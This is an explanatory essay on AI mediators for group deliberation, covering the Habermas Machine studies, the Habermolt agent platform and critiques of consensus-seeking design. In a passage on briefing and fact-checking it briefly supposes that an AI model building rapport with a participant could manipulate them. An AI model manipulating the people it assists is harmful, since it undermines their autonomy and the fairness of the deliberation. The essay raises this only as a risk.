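A mediator that maximises approval could write only what most members think. To test for this, the researchers used a language model to turn each opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured where each text fell on a line between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to the question, and estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the group statement's position.

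In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because people who disliked the first version wrote critiques and the machine took account of them.

The members tended to move the other way, toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. So a minority could gain influence over the text while losing supporters. The weights are also averages based on a rough measure, since a written opinion's position on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with its author's own rating. Chooi and colleagues point out that a good average does not guarantee that the minority in a particular group is protected.

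### Newer models and uses outside the laboratory

All these experiments used Chinchilla, a 2022 model far weaker than current ones. Tessler and colleagues found that their small reward model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that they had prompted but not fine-tuned. This was good evidence in 2024 that training on people's rankings helped, but the same training might not still give an advantage over the models of late 2026, which probably write better drafts and may predict people's preferences better too. The findings about people, such as the value of a critique round, should depend less on the model.

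It is also unclear how much the simulated election adds. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that it raised endorsement more than any other part of the machine. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports no clear improvement from raising the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50 in a version of the procedure rebuilt on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. But language models scored those statements, so the result can't refute the earlier finding, which came from human ratings.

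Several experiments from 2026 used newer models in related roles but did not repeat the 2024 procedure. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, groups decided how to divide money between charities. Groups with no facilitator gained 28.9 points on a consensus score, and groups using one of the AI facilitation strategies gained 26.4, a difference well within the margin of error. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, people's opinions changed by about the same amount overall whether or not an AI had first helped them reflect. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, groups chose between candidates when one was objectively the best. An AI that facilitated the whole group was better at bringing out the relevant facts, while AI help for each individual was better at turning what they knew into the right choice. Together, these results suggest that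 adding a capable model to a discussion does not reliably produce agreement, and that the details of the procedure matter a good deal.

Participants in the experiments had no stake in the outcome and little reason to misstate their opinions, which would change in a real decision. Tessler, Evans and colleagues list insincere input and behaviour under real political stakes as open questions. Some people may also decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

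Related methods have begun to reach the public. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point to early evidence that a similar tool, Supernotes, can improve the fact-checking notes that users write on the social network X. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of the same name that Bakker has also worked on. Each user's AI agent interviews them, then writes opinions and ranks statements on their behalf. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from these rankings. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

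Habermolt saves people time by removing them from most of the discussion, but this seems to have a drawback. Opinions that agents wrote from memory, without interviewing their users on the topic, were more alike than those written after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words.

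## What the work is for: common ground, equality and political freedom

Botvinick and Summerfield set out their shared purpose in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay they and nine colleagues prepared for a Columbia University workshop in April 2025. It opens with a case from American medicine. In the early 2000s, critics asked whether the formula for allocating donated kidneys was fair to older patients and took enough account of urgency. Replacing it took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. Doctors and patient groups praised the new formula, which weighs ten factors. Tessler, Evans and colleagues want to know whether AI could help the public do this kind of work much faster and with many more people.

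### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that three democratic goals are hard to achieve together: broad participation, political equality (everyone's voice counts the same) and meaningful deliberation. Familiar methods tend to achieve only two of them.

| Method | Participation | Equality | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass voting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open online forums | Yes | No | Sometimes |
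| Deliberative polls | No | Yes | Yes |

In a deliberative poll, organisers brief a representative sample of people, have them discuss an issue in small groups and then measure their views again. It works with a few hundred people but is hard to extend to a whole country.

The amount of text a language model could read at once used to limit how many people could take part. Tessler, Evans and colleagues estimate that this amount rose about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. But nobody can easily check whether a statement is faithful to 1,000 opinions, and a system that seeks approval from so many people may settle on something short and bland. The researchers propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, then among the ten clusters. People could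 inspect the statements at every level.

However, layers could make the treatment of minorities worse. If six votes out of ten decide the matter at every level, a position can win with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. A view held by one person at each table could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people share it. Participation is also the goal with the least evidence, since the experiments used groups of five or fewer.

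On equality, Tessler, Evans and colleagues look for unfairness in each part of the machine. The candidate statements may leave out some views. The reward model may predict some people's rankings less accurately than others', for example those of people who don't write in standard English. This would be like giving some voters a confusing ballot, which an impartial count would not fix. The researchers suggest showing people the machine's predictions so that they can correct them, and prompting them with a question when a prediction is uncertain.

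They accept that the Habermas Machine combined opinions without checking whether those opinions were well informed. An AI could brief people before they deliberate, help them put their views into words or check facts during the discussion. The researchers see a risk here too, because an assistant that builds rapport with someone is also well placed to manipulate them.

Botvinick and Summerfield want AI to draft proposals for people to amend, approve or reject, not to make binding decisions. Some of the most practical uses they see are local, such as in school boards and neighbourhood associations.

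### What AI could do to democracy more broadly

Both men also signed a wider review with 21 other researchers, including staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (2025), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues sort the effects of AI into three kinds:

- Epistemic effects change how well citizens can make informed choices.
- Material effects change the machinery of democracy, such as elections and public services.
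- Foundational effects change the principles underneath, such as accountability and the spread of power.

Their 2024 preprint, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, gives evidence of dangers and opportunities in each. On the epistemic side, political messages written by GPT-3 moved support for a policy by about 2–4%, but three studies found no significant gain from tailoring messages to the reader. When a language model suggested more civil wording to Americans arguing about gun control, they accepted it about two-thirds of the time, and their conversations improved. On the material side, leading models gave inaccurate answers to more than half of a set of practical questions about voting in the US. These results come from old models, so they are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

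The foundational effects are harder to measure. Officials might blame a machine for a failed policy, or governments might use AI to centralise power. Summerfield and colleagues also hope AI could give citizens a larger part in making policy and even in designing institutions.

A mediator could have effects of all three kinds. It has an epistemic effect when it helps five people understand an issue. If ministers used it to learn what thousands of people want, it would become part of how government works, and if its statements began to replace votes, it would change the basis on which governments claim authority. Evidence that it works in a small group therefore supports only the first of these uses.

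### Is agreement the right aim?

Some political theorists think the machine pursues the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues roughly as follows:

1. The machine's designers rely on Habermas for the idea that ideal deliberation ends in agreement.
2. Habermas meant something weaker. People who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but they need not reach it, and in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable".
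3. Whatever a group decides, its members must stay free to reopen the question, and even to challenge the rules of the discussion.
4. The machine has to produce an agreement. It cannot finish by reporting that people's positions are irreconcilable.
5. It therefore judges deliberation by its product, when democratic legitimacy comes from the process.

Scholars dispute the second premise, and some criticise Habermas for making consensus the goal of communication. But the argument does not depend on his view, because a discussion may still be worthwhile if it leaves people divided.

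The fourth premise matters more, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues have an answer to it, although they were not replying to Palomo Hernández. They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. It can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation.

This defence works well for what such a machine could do, but less well for the one they tested. The 2024 system chose statements by predicted and actual rankings, and its training did not specifically reward an accurate account of a disagreement, so such an account could win only if members preferred it. But Palomo Hernández goes too far in claiming that the machine treats its final statement as closed to further debate. Its designers present the statements as proposals, and participants could rate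 a winning statement poorly.

A related objection is that people have no contact with each other. In Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who also signed the democracy review, imagines people in separate pods who talk only to the machine, and denies that this is deliberation. He thinks friction and emotional reactions help people discover the values behind an opponent's position. Palomo Hernández adds that participants who changed their minds had read a text that an algorithm predicted they would accept, rather than heard an argument from a peer.

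Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite Sætra's objection and concede part of it. Working separately frees people from social pressure but gives them little chance to build trust or empathy. They consider it an empirical question whether a good and lasting proposal needs either. They add that a policy usually affects many people who took no part in the discussion, so a method that includes more of them has a benefit to weigh against the loss of contact. This argument seems right for a committee that needs an agreed text, but it is less convincing for a divided town, where the residents' distrust of each other may be the main problem.

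Alessandro Volpe, a moral philosopher in Milan, is more sympathetic. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, he accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but he worries about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is and what idea of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as arguing that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in speaking for themselves.

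### Who chooses what to optimise?

Palomo Hernández also argues that choosing an algorithm's goal is political. An algorithm needs a definite goal, but people disagree about what "fair" or "socially beneficial" means, and more data cannot settle that disagreement. Whoever chooses the goal therefore takes a side. At DeepMind, the researchers chose it without any democratic control.

Palomo Hernández thinks the researchers also influenced the agenda. A language model generated the discussion questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers then removed questions likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. The examples included whether horoscopes are good for people and whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, wording that may suggest taxes have already gone up a lot. He also suspects a commercial motive, since the public may worry less and demand less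 regulation of Google if it sees AI helping democracy.

Some of his criticisms are weaker than others. He calls the designers' idea of fairness utilitarian, but that description fits the 2022 consensus model, which averages predicted approval, better than the Habermas Machine, which uses ranked voting. He grants that the machine does not strictly include the writing of questions, so another group could use its own. A commercial motive does not make the findings false, and the researchers have published their questions and data for others to check.

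The central premise still holds, since an experiment can only show what follows from each definition of what a group wants. Tessler, Evans and colleagues largely agree, and describe the voting rule as a transparent lever that designers could adjust to give minorities more weight. But they leave open who should train and run the system, and therefore who would set the voting rule.

Giving up agreement as the goal would not remove the choice either. Zaghouani proposes scoring each candidate statement by several standards at once:

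score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how much of the criticism that people marked as important is left out. If β, γ and δ are all zero, the formula maximises only approval. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on acceptable ranges for the weights before the discussion began. Every statement would include a line listing the remaining conflicts, and people could challenge any clause that misrepresented them.

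This is an improvement because it makes the political choice visible, but Zaghouani offers it as a blueprint and has not tried it on a real group. People who disagree about policy may also disagree about the weights, and would then need another procedure to settle that disagreement.

### Delegating participation to an AI

All of these proposals still require people to read and write, which limits how many will take part. The 2024 preprint raises a more radical possibility: AI agents could vote on people's behalf, so that governments could hold an "election" on every decision. Summerfield and colleagues call using such proxies for high-stakes decisions controversial. Habermolt, the platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users, offers some early evidence on whether people still participate when agents act for them.

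Each agent keeps a written memory of its user's views. On a schedule the user sets, it looks for open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It can join a discussion without the user knowing that it exists. As a safeguard, users can correct anything their agent has written, and each week the platform emails them one of the agent's recent actions, chosen for the risk that it misrepresents them.

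Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions written from memory were within each discussion. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their similarity averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. One explanation is that the agents partly express the language model's habits instead of the user's views. If so, people do not have an equal say even when their agents have equal votes.

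Few users used the safeguard. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, eight had ever revised one. The figures don't show whether the others were satisfied with the opinions or had never checked them. When a user does correct the agent's memory, the change affects only future discussions, so earlier mistakes remain until the user finds and corrects each one.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. Low and colleagues had two language models rate statements from ten discussions. The platform's own method did best at producing statements that agents would recognise as theirs, but those statements scored only 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A single model prompted to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9, but its statements represented the group somewhat less well. Tessler, Evans and colleagues had feared that statements for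 large groups would be similarly bland.

An earlier study of such agents, which Summerfield co-wrote, set the standard that a group should reach the same result as if the person had taken part. Deliberation is also supposed to let people change their minds after hearing others, and even an agent that met this standard would leave that out. Low and colleagues say that Habermolt cannot yet show whether delegation lets people do this. So far, the platform has widened participation mainly by counting agents as participants, so it faces a new form of the trilemma.

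### What each man has said and done alone

In January 2025, while still at Google DeepMind, Botvinick gave the talk *Can AI Save Democracy?* at Harvard's Kempner Institute. In his abstract he described widespread distrust of democratic institutions and a trend towards illiberal politics, partly blamed on digital technology. He asked whether AI might instead help reinvigorate democracy, and gave the research on common ground as one example.

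Judging by Princeton University Press's description, Botvinick's book *AI and Political Freedom* (October 2026) gives much more space to the dangers of AI. He expects AI to damage democratic institutions where they are weakest and to help leaders who want to rule as autocrats. He warns that mass unemployment could make people receptive to authoritarian appeals, a security crisis could give a government an excuse to abuse emergency powers, and the use of AI in intelligence work could lead to surveillance of political opponents. He wants to reinforce existing institutions and, in the longer run, build richer forms of citizen participation.

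That last proposal is in line with the hopes of the 2025 talk, so the book seems to change the emphasis rather than reverse the earlier view. Given the book's concerns, though, the Habermas Machine looks more limited. A mediator might help citizens take part, but it could do little to stop a government from abusing emergency powers. It could even increase the danger of surveillance, because it collects people's private political opinions in writing. The joint essay lists the privacy of those opinions as an unsolved problem.

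Botvinick now works on these dangers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2026 the company announced that he would lead work on AI and the rule of law at its new Anthropic Institute. It set up the institute to report what it learns about the effects of powerful AI and to work with people outside the company on the risks. Botvinick is also a senior fellow at Yale Law School, according to iCivics' *Matthew Botvinick*.

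Summerfield went to the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. His book *These Strange New Minds* (2025) is about how AI learned to talk and what that means. His job and the book's subject are weak evidence of his politics, and they do not show whether he shares Botvinick's fear of autocracy or puts more hope in AI mediation. The democracy review does not settle this either, because although Summerfield is its first author, it has 22 other authors, including Botvinick. There is no sign here of a real disagreement between the two men, although they have different subjects and employers.

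The researchers' employers matter most for the question of who should run an AI mediator. Summerfield and colleagues warn in the preprint that companies may end up making choices about AI that belong to democratic governments. But some of the companies' involvement is hard to see in the preprint. Bakker, Tessler and the philosopher Iason Gabriel signed it as independent contributors, although the mediation essay lists all three under Google DeepMind. Botvinick listed only Yale Law School as his affiliation, although he still worked at Google DeepMind. The preprint includes a disclaimer that the opinions are personal.

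Handing the mediator to a government would replace the commercial interest with a political one, since ministers would gain from a statement showing that the public agrees with them. Most of the dangers Botvinick lists involve governments abusing their power. His argument is therefore a reason to keep a mediator independent of the state as well as of the companies that build it, though he and Summerfield have not proposed in their joint work which independent body should run it.
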